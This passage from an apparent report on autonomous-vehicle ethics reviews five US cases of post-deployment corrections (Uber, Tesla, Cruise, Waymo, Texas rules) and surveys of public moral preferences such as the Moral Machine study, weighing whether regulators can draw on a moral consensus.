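Under the directive, people can claim only for actual damage, such as an injury or a broken bicycle, and the preamble says that discrimination alone should not trigger liability. If driverless cars pass a cyclist too closely every morning, she has no claim until one of them causes such damage.

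An injured person's right to compensation under the directive normally expires ten years after the car reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. A manufacturer may therefore still control how a twelve-year-old car passes cyclists, even though it is no longer liable under the directive if the car hits one.

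## What has been corrected after deployment, and what did it take?

Developers, authorities and courts can all change how cars behave after release, but they may not do so in time. Five American cases show who acted, what prompted them and whether the change worked. One comes from testing and one from a system that only assists a human driver, so both are weaker evidence about autonomous vehicles than the three that involve robotaxis.

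The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also a federal agency, investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them.

### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded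 its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It did not detect that she was fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber's engineers had made this failure more likely. Their software assigned a probable goal, such as continuing along a lane, to every road user except pedestrians who weren't near a crossing. It could still predict from a person's movement that she would cross if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never did that with Herzberg. Rappler quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

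Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to cars, and signs directed pedestrians to a crossing 380 feet away. But the law also requires drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian, and Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber built its software around where people should cross, although it had good reason to know that they also crossed elsewhere.

Uber had also decided to delay emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the car needed to brake very hard or abruptly to avoid a crash, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the human took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the crash was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to a set limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake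 hard just to make a crash less severe.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact instead of delaying, and had the faster brake response that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy.

Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for such gaps, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

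Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the suspension of its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, its software allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept a person's tracking history when it reclassified them. It also braked immediately in an emergency, even if braking could only make the crash less severe.

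Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software and told the NTSB that the car would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The simulation is weak evidence that the software would handle other surprises, because the engineers already knew about this crash. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The company had seen no rise in false alarms there, but this doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

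Since the car was still in testing, the Tempe case is not an example of a correction after deployment. If anything, it supports settling some requirements early. A team could easily have written and tested a requirement that the car expect pedestrians away from crossings before it went onto public roads.

### A deliberate rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla deliberately introduced a "rolling stop" in an update for drivers testing Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. According to Hill (2022), the car could go through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, but only if it met seven conditions.

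Hill found no stated reason for the feature. Tesla may have wanted its cars to drive more like people, who often roll through an empty junction, or to avoid annoying the drivers behind. Several experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues favoured a similar exception for a car stuck behind a cyclist. But a rolling stop relies on the car detecting everyone nearby, and it removes the little extra time that a full stop gives a pedestrian the cameras have missed.

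NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes how Tesla withdrew a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs. The feature had been available for 15 months when Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss it. On 20 January, ten days after the first recorded meeting, the company decided to recall the software. An over-the-air update then disabled the feature in 53,822 cars.

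Tesla recalled its rolling-stop feature although no one had shown that it had hurt anyone. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, nevertheless described the feature as a safety defect.

Removing the setting did not make the cars stop every time. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). Engineers can use an update to switch off a feature they added on purpose, but it is harder to guarantee that the software will never behave the same way for another reason.

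### Moving after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and that the car pulled over while she was trapped underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her, but she survived.

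CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* describes three errors identified by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without those errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

Cruise's designers had decided whether a car should clear the lane after a collision, but their answer depended on the car knowing what it had hit. They also needed to decide how certain the car had to be before it moved. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 200 times as bad as the expected harm from blocking the lane. The car should stay put if there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that someone is underneath. A car that acts only on the most likely explanation will sometimes move when it shouldn't.

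Cruise told regulators about the crash, but its early accounts to some of them left out the dragging. In meetings the day after the crash, according to Cruise, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found no proof that staff had intended to deceive anyone. Even so, regulators can't order the right correction if they don't know what the car did, and much of their information about this crash came from Cruise.

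SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permits. On 8 November, about five weeks after the October crash, federal regulators posted documents for a recall of all 950 Cruise cars. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated software would keep the cars stationary in similar cases.

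The consequences for the company lasted much longer. Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its staff. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations. Cruise had halted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody learned much about how well the new rule worked in traffic.

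### Driving past school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, attributes this to a design meant to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be blocking the bus, it put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of waiting for the children, and the car moved on.

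Waymo had built this feature into its cars earlier, but it caused the violations only after a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the cars began to treat themselves as obstacles to stationary buses. A company therefore has to repeat its tests of moral requirements even after updates that seem unrelated to those requirements.

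The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault occurred on 22 September, and the company's own monitoring detected it. That month an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

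Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. A company safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had received it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo attributes the discovery to its own analysis, so it is unclear how much the federal investigation sped up the fix.

The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo refused because it thought its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

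Waymo's refusal to stop the service for a few hours a day was itself a moral decision. Stopping would have removed the danger at once, but it would have inconvenienced passengers and reduced the company's income. Waymo made that choice for everyone, although the district represented the children at risk. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that, according to the district, violations continued after the updates, with five in November and one on 1 December.

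On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a formal recall after considering, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Every affected car already had the new software by then, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it committed Waymo to a remedy that the regulator could later check the cars against. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

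The violations had not ended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out and children were waiting at the kerb. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

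Changing the planner's priorities could not have prevented this mistake, because the car followed advice it had requested from a human. Waymo would have needed to train its assistants differently, show them better images, or make the car keep waiting while its own sensors still detected the signals. Human help after deployment adds another way for the car to violate a moral requirement.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. Later changes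 may have succeeded, but the lack of citations is weak evidence because someone has to catch a violation for it to be cited, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

### Getting out of the way of an ambulance

Robotaxis have also blocked police, fire and ambulance crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links new state requirements to such incidents.

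Designers can cause this problem by being cautious. An ADS that fails or can't continue safely has to reach a "minimal risk condition", which normally means stopping the car. Stopping protects the passengers and the people nearby, but on a narrow street it may trap a fire engine behind a car with no driver to move it, which could harm someone waiting for help several streets away. That harm would not appear in a company's crash statistics, because the car hasn't hit anyone.

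Texas lawmakers responded to the spread of robotaxis and driverless lorries with Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began enforcing its requirements on 28 May 2026, a date that Dallas Express' *Texas Self-Driving Law Takes Effect TODAY* gives. Commercial operators now need the state's authorization. According to TxDMV (2026), an applicant must certify that each vehicle:

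- complies with Texas traffic law;
- carries a recording device;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails;
- has the required registration and insurance.

Applicants must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has received their plans for dealing with emergency crews. The department's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox.

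The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can revoke a company's authorization or restrict its operations without revoking it, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Police still enforce traffic law on the road. A public complaint process opened on 2 June, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). TxDMV could not yet use these powers during the Austin school district's dispute with Waymo in 2025, because the law was in effect but the state had not begun to enforce the authorization requirement. A district with the same complaint today could take it to TxDMV.

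The rules give Texas more control over companies but don't specify exactly how a car should behave. A company certifies that the state has received its plan, not that the state has judged the plan to be good. The certification also doesn't settle whether a robotaxi should mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, or how sure it must be that nobody is standing there. A strong rule to clear the way for emergency vehicles could have dangerous side effects, just as a rule about not holding up priority vehicles caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

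### Comparing the corrections

| Case | What the design left open or decided badly | Who suffered harm or danger | Who noticed | What brought the change | Time taken | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 (testing) | No goal for pedestrians away from crossings; delayed emergency braking | A pedestrian, who died | Uber and investigators, after the crash | Uber's halt to testing, Arizona's suspension, and reviews | Nine months until testing resumed | Little evidence above 25 mph |
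| Tesla's rolling stop, 2020–2022 (driver assistance) | Cars could roll through stop signs | People at junctions; no known injuries | NHTSA discussed it with Tesla | Recall after two meetings | 15 months from release to recall decision | Feature removed, but a 2023 recall again cited incomplete stops |
| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Car pulled over without knowing that a woman was underneath | A pedestrian, severely injured | Cruise; some regulators learned of the dragging later | Permit suspensions and a recall | About five weeks from crash to recall | Little evidence, because the service stopped |
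| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | Not blocking a bus overrode waiting for it | Schoolchildren; no collisions reported from the recalled fault | Waymo, a television station and a school district | Waymo's update, a federal investigation and a recall | Eight weeks from first known event to full update | More violations followed; NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 |
| Robotaxis and emergency crews, Texas rules of 2026 | How a stopped car makes way | People waiting for help, and the crews | First responders whom the cars blocked | State law requiring authorization and response plans | Nine months from the law taking effect to enforcement | Too early to know |

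These cases weaken the claim that a car's behaviour is practically fixed once it is on the road. Waymo installed the update in its whole fleet within 18 days of its committee's approval. Tesla was slower to start but decided quickly once the regulator became involved. The engineering usually took less time than it took for somebody to recognise the behaviour as a problem, or for lawmakers to give an agency the power to deal with it.

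But besides speed, the fourth premise includes the claim that later changes may be costly or meet resistance. Uber lost nine months of road testing, and Cruise lost its permits and much of its staff. Musk disputed the need for Tesla's recall, and Waymo refused to suspend its service at school times. The violations after Waymo's fix also suggest that a company can install an update in every car without correcting the behaviour.

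Most of the changes came only after someone had been harmed or had complained. The rolling stop is a partial exception, because Tesla withdrew it without knowing of any crash. Herzberg's family and the woman in San Francisco could seek compensation, but the better software that followed protected only people who encountered the cars later.

### Choices that leave no record

The five cases are not a fair sample. We know about them because someone noticed a behaviour, objected to it and documented it. Choices that nobody noticed, or that people noticed but failed to change, leave no recall report. The cases therefore can't show what share of bad moral choices companies eventually correct.

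The bias also works in the other direction. A manufacturer may find a dangerous passing distance in simulation or in its own road data and correct it in a routine update before anyone is hurt. The public would probably never learn of it. So harm or complaint preceded most of these corrections, but that may not be true of corrections in general.

School buses were also unusually easy to monitor. The bus in the January incident had exterior cameras, including some for photographing vehicles that ignored the stop arm. The law said clearly what drivers had to do, and school district staff could collect the recordings and write to Waymo. A cyclist whom driverless cars often pass too closely usually has none of these advantages. She may have no recording, may not know whether other cyclists have the same experience, and may live where the law sets no minimum distance. Her complaint is about how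 the cars distribute risk among road users, and a single pass may not look alarming.

The evidence also comes only from the United States. Its regulators publish recall reports and investigation files, and its companies have put large driverless fleets on public roads. Where authorities publish less, there may be cases that outsiders can't see.

### Faults or dilemmas?

The engineers had to make the cars follow standards that society already held, and none of the cars had to choose between two victims. In most cases, the right behavior was obvious once people understood what had happened. Hardly anyone thinks a car should ignore a pedestrian because she is crossing in the wrong place, or drive off with a woman trapped underneath. Waymo's cars did face a conflict between two duties, but Texas law had already settled which came first.

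Some of the cases involved harder choices, which the corrections mostly avoided. Uber's one-second delay was a crude response to a real conflict, because braking late endangers the person in front, while braking for a false alarm endangers the driver behind. Uber removed the delay and tested at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms did not increase, so it did not have to say how many needless emergency stops at 45 mph would be acceptable to save one pedestrian. After Cruise's recall, its cars were to stay still in cases like the San Francisco crash, but the software still needs a threshold for moving when it can't reliably identify what the car has hit. Texas left the companies to decide how far a robotaxi should go to let an ambulance pass.

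Tesla's rolling stop comes closest to being a moral disagreement settled after release. Some drivers see no harm in rolling slowly through an empty junction, while others think a car should always obey the stop sign. Tesla's software allowed the rolling stop, and the regulator, NHTSA, in effect sided with those who object to it. Traffic law already required a full stop, so NHTSA did not have to decide how much risk the convenience justified.

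Suppose the disputed setting had instead allowed Tesla's cars to pass cyclists at 1 metre, in a state with no minimum passing distance. An update could have widened the gap to 1.5 metres just as easily. But the regulator would have had no clear rule to cite, as it did with stop signs, and Tesla could have argued that the wider gap would put its passengers closer to oncoming lorries. Someone would have had to decide which distance was right before anyone could correct the cars.

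## Is there a moral consensus for regulation to use?

A regulator who told manufacturers how much room to leave a cyclist would have to justify that distance to the passengers it puts at more risk. The simplest justification would be that society already agrees on the distance, but "moral consensus" can mean at least three things, and they can conflict.

Shared preferences are the answers that most people give in surveys, for example that a car should spare two pedestrians rather than one. Considered agreement is what people still accept after hearing the facts and one another's arguments, as in a citizens' jury. Settled principles are those a society has already written into its constitution or accepted in human-rights law, such as equal treatment regardless of sex or race. A government can learn from a survey what people would welcome, but it must follow a constitutional principle even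 when most voters would prefer something else.

### Forty million decisions

The largest study of shared preferences began in 2016 as an online game. In each scene, an autonomous vehicle could not avoid an accident, and it would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred, in sessions of 13 scenes. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

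The scenes differed in nine ways, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. To separate these effects, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with one feature than those with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenes. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women.

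Even the strong preferences were not unanimous. The gap for age was 0.49, roughly what would result if players saved the younger group in three out of four scenes. Some players who saved older people may have been responding to another feature of the scene, but many decisions still went against the majority.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. Players there cared more than others about sparing the young, women and people of high status, and less about sparing humans over pets.

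Some of these differences follow social conditions. Players in more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters less equally, and players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which reuses the data to test robots, lists country scores from 0 (weakest preference) to 1 (strongest). For saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means its players had the weakest preference of the 117 countries ranked, not that they were indifferent to group size.

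A regulator could not simply copy these preferences into law. A rule to save executives before homeless people would violate the principle that people have equal standing regardless of wealth. The preference for saving the young also contradicts the German ethics commission's 2017 rule against distinctions based on personal features. A disproportionate number of the players were men in their twenties and thirties. This may matter less than it seems, because no preference changed direction with the players' age, sex, income, education, politics or religion. But the players were also volunteers, and people who choose to play such a game may differ from other people in ways that the researchers did not measure.

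### Cars that people praise but would not buy

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people may approve of a rule without wanting to live under it. In the first of their six online surveys of Americans in 2015, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

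In another survey, people imagined riding with a family member. They still tended to think the car should sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of people, but their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

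These answers may be consistent, since someone can vote for a tax and still wish not to pay it. But the participants didn't want the government to enforce the sacrifice either. Average support for enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

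They also warn that these attitudes come from the beginning of a public debate and may not last. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and the participants were imagining buying one. A robotaxi passenger doesn't buy a car, and may worry more about the fare than about an accident that will almost certainly never happen.

### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine gave its players no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. Someone who thought a car should ignore sex still had to save either the man or the woman. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this forced choice had produced the apparent wish for unequal treatment. It asked some British and American participants to choose between two groups, and gave others a third option, to treat both groups' lives equally.

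When participants had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. In a later experiment, 89.9% preferred a car that used only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also used age, sex and status. Bigman and Gray argue that if a survey forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might reveal a racial bias but would not show that people want racist cars on the road.

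Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, argue in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording helped to produce this result, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Few people might have chosen to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though that describes the same policy as the third option. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

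Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. On social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same players' choices in the game had favoured high-status people. On age, most still wanted to favour the young. But the sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier decisions, which may have discouraged some players from moving them to the middle.

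More recent work suggests that equal treatment is ambiguous. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. This does not settle what the car should do, since an impartial car could choose at random, alternate between victims from one accident to the next, or stay on course. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group discussion, treats random choice as the equal option, though it is only one of these.

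The choice of rule can affect how many people die. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule to stay on course kills both. Choosing at random among all three paths has a one in three chance of killing both. To avoid a needless death, the designer has to combine two rules, first ruling out the path that kills more people and then choosing at random between the other two.

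Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants dilemmas in which the third option was always one of these specific rules. Participants chose the impartial rule in 90% of cases involving a man and a woman, 74% involving a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41% involving a child and an elderly person. They liked staying on course best (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). The sample was small, but the result for age is well below the support for ignoring age that Bigman and Gray had found, which was 77% with their original wording and 61% with the more neutral one. Depending on which figure it cited, a regulator could claim a large majority for ignoring age or a majority against it.

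In most of these surveys, the car also knows who will die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a study in which the outcomes were uncertain. Participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this would produce the best result. This is close to Hölzer's proposal that cars in a crash should brake and not swerve. People may therefore agree more easily on what a car should do when the consequences are uncertain than on whose life it should save when it knows the outcome.

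### Should preferences set the rules?

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason to consider public opinion. Even if ethicists agreed on a solution, they write, the ethicists' work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree" and refused to use the cars or accept them on the road. A government may reject the preference for saving children, but it should then be ready to explain why and to face the public's anger when a car kills a child to save an adult. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a small laboratory study, offers some support, since its participants found a car's decision more acceptable when it matched their own.

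Mbrice and colleagues suggest that a car could learn ethics from what people do rather than what philosophers prescribe. They regard inconsistency in human preferences as "a feature", not a failure of moral reasoning. But engineers can't work out what to build from inconsistent preferences alone. If people approve of a sacrifice as citizens and reject it as customers, someone has to decide which answer to reward in training.

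The philosopher John Harris called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let preferences gathered in surveys decide who lives and who dies. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote Harris and agree that a widespread preference can be wrong. Smaller studies have found that some people would save compatriots before foreigners, or discriminate by race, class or disability. Majorities once believed that women were inferior to men, and a survey at the time would have recorded that belief.

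Savulescu and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea of leaving the question to moral theory. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and they also rely on intuitions, which the wording of a case can influence just as it influences other people's. In a democracy, the public should also have a part in making the rules. They propose a procedure that uses preferences as evidence:

1. Researchers collect preferences and discard those that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample.
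2. Citizens' juries or similar groups discuss the results, where this is feasible.
3. Policymakers with ethical and technical advice compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories.
4. They reject preferences that most reasonable theories reject, however popular these are, and give more weight to those that several theories support.

When applied to the Moral Machine, the procedure rules out sex as a reason to save someone because all the main theories reject it. Saving the greater number has more support. Utilitarians accept it because it does the most good. Contractualists, who ask what rule people would choose without knowing who they would be in the accident, accept it because it improves everyone's chances. A strict Kantian view forbids trading some people's rights for others' benefit, but few people accept everything that view implies. In a separate study of scarce intensive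 care, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two preferred to toss a coin. The question of age remains open because the case for saving a child over an 80-year-old is much stronger than the case for saving that child over a 20-year-old.

The procedure is less helpful in everyday driving. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, suppose you had an equal chance of being the cyclist or the passenger. Your average risk would be 1.5 millionths on the path close to the cyclist and 1.6 millionths on the middle path, so you might choose the closer path. But if you cared most about avoiding the worst position, you would choose the middle path, where nobody's risk exceeds 1.7 millionths. Contractualists disagree about which of these attitudes is reasonable. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ready method for resolving cases in which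 the theories conflict.

Discussion does not always bring people closer together either. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate autonomous vehicles, or work in related fields, about moral dilemmas. In one case, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then challenged each answer by changing the details, for example by putting more people in the car. Sixteen experts changed their minds about at least one case, eleven wavered without settling on a new view, thirteen held firm, and six avoided the question.

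The experts also appealed to different principles. Seventeen relied on the number of lives at stake, while ten put great weight on traffic rules. One of them would keep the car on the road even if several passengers died, because the "pedestrian has nothing to do with it". These were individual interviews, mostly with people working in Western countries, so a jury that met for several days might do better. But they show how easily even people who know the technology can back away from a confident first answer.

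Agreement may be easier to reach about ordinary traffic. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge drivers in everyday scenes where no life was at stake. The scenes differed in the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. The ethicists tended to reach similar judgements even though they favoured different moral theories, which is encouraging for anyone writing rules about considerate driving. However, the experiment did not vary how a driver divided risk between two people, which regulators would have to decide when setting a passing distance.

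Some engineers already use the Moral Machine survey selectively. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) takes from it the principles that cars should put humans before pets and save more lives. But the paper also requires equal treatment of individuals, even though the survey's players strongly favoured the young. It defends this requirement with a psychological theory of fairness. The choice is sensible, but it depends on a moral principle that could not have come from the survey.

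### Waiting for agreement

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) argues that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (Wilk, 2019) describes a similar proposal to deploy autonomous systems only in situations where there is a consensus on the relevant ethical issues.

Anderson and Anderson built a program to help ethicists find such a consensus. The ethicists describe a case, score how far each possible action satisfies or violates various duties, and say which action is better. The program then looks for the most general rule that fits all their verdicts. One example is when a car should take control from its human driver. The ethicists would let a driver speed to get a passenger to hospital, but would have the car take over if the driver is about to hit someone and hasn't braked. Where ethicists disagree,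 the program can show whether they are considering different duties, judging the facts differently or giving the same duties different weights.

The proposal would protect people from bearing risks under a rule they could reasonably reject. It would also give manufacturers a reason to take part in public debate before release, because they couldn't sell their cars without an agreement. But it would have to specify who must agree. Requiring every ethicist to agree would give each of them a veto, and philosophers have disagreed about Foot's trolley problem since 1967. A simple majority of the public would be easier to obtain, but that majority might approve of a prejudice.

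Waiting for a consensus also does harm, because people keep driving in the meantime. According to Waymo's published data, its cars had about three serious crashes, roughly 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even a perfect moral rule could have improved the outcomes of only those three or so.

Waiting would also have left far more cyclists injured. A cyclist may still think that the cars put too much of the remaining risk on her, but keeping the cars off the road would leave her among human drivers, who each decide how closely to pass her. When a fleet is this much safer than human drivers, waiting for full agreement does too much harm. A new company without such a record can't make the same argument, because its cars might be no safer than the drivers they replace.

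A narrower version of the proposal is easier to defend. The authority could allow autonomous cars on roads where the disputed choices seldom arise, and keep them off narrow lanes with fast lorries until it has set a rule. Some people would go without a service, but most of the safety benefit would remain. The authority could also require a cautious response that most people accept, such as waiting behind the cyclist when there isn't room for everyone. This would reduce the disagreement but not end it, because waiting has risks too.

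### What is firm enough to fix before release

The safest principle to start with is putting people before property. Cecchini and colleagues describe a virtual reality driving experiment in which participants tended to protect humans before animals, and animals before objects. Goodall's proposed rules likewise put preventing injury above preventing property damage. But this agreement doesn't settle how much property damage is acceptable to reduce a given risk of injury. Nearly everyone would wreck a parked car to save a child, but few would want a car to hit a wall to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone's arm.

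The rule against ranking people by personal traits has broader support, at least for sex, race and social status. Large majorities choose equal treatment in surveys that offer it, a ranking by sex conflicts with the main moral theories, and Bigman and Gray trace the principle to the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It is also easy to implement, since a planner can leave such traits out, as the Munich planner does. But constitutional rights mainly restrain governments and the Universal Declaration is not a treaty, so a legislature would usually have to write the principle into vehicle rules to ensure that it binds manufacturers.

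Leaving personal traits out of the planner doesn't guarantee equal safety. Cameras may still detect some people less reliably. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also argued that safety-critical features should not be available only to people who can afford premium systems. Someone who supports equality in a survey about a failing brake may not have considered either problem.

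Age is more contested, because many people want cars to favour children. Regulators can partly satisfy them without ranking lives. A car can slow down near a school because children run into the road without looking, just as it would for anyone else whose movements were hard to predict. That leaves disagreement only about the very rare case in which the car must hit either a child or an adult.

People show no comparable agreement on whether to protect passengers or other road users. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found in experiments that people who took the pedestrian's point of view were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least willing. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians saved increased, but those who took the passenger's view still differed from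 the others even at the most extreme numbers. Most people are both pedestrians and passengers, so their survey answers may partly depend on which role the question brought to mind.

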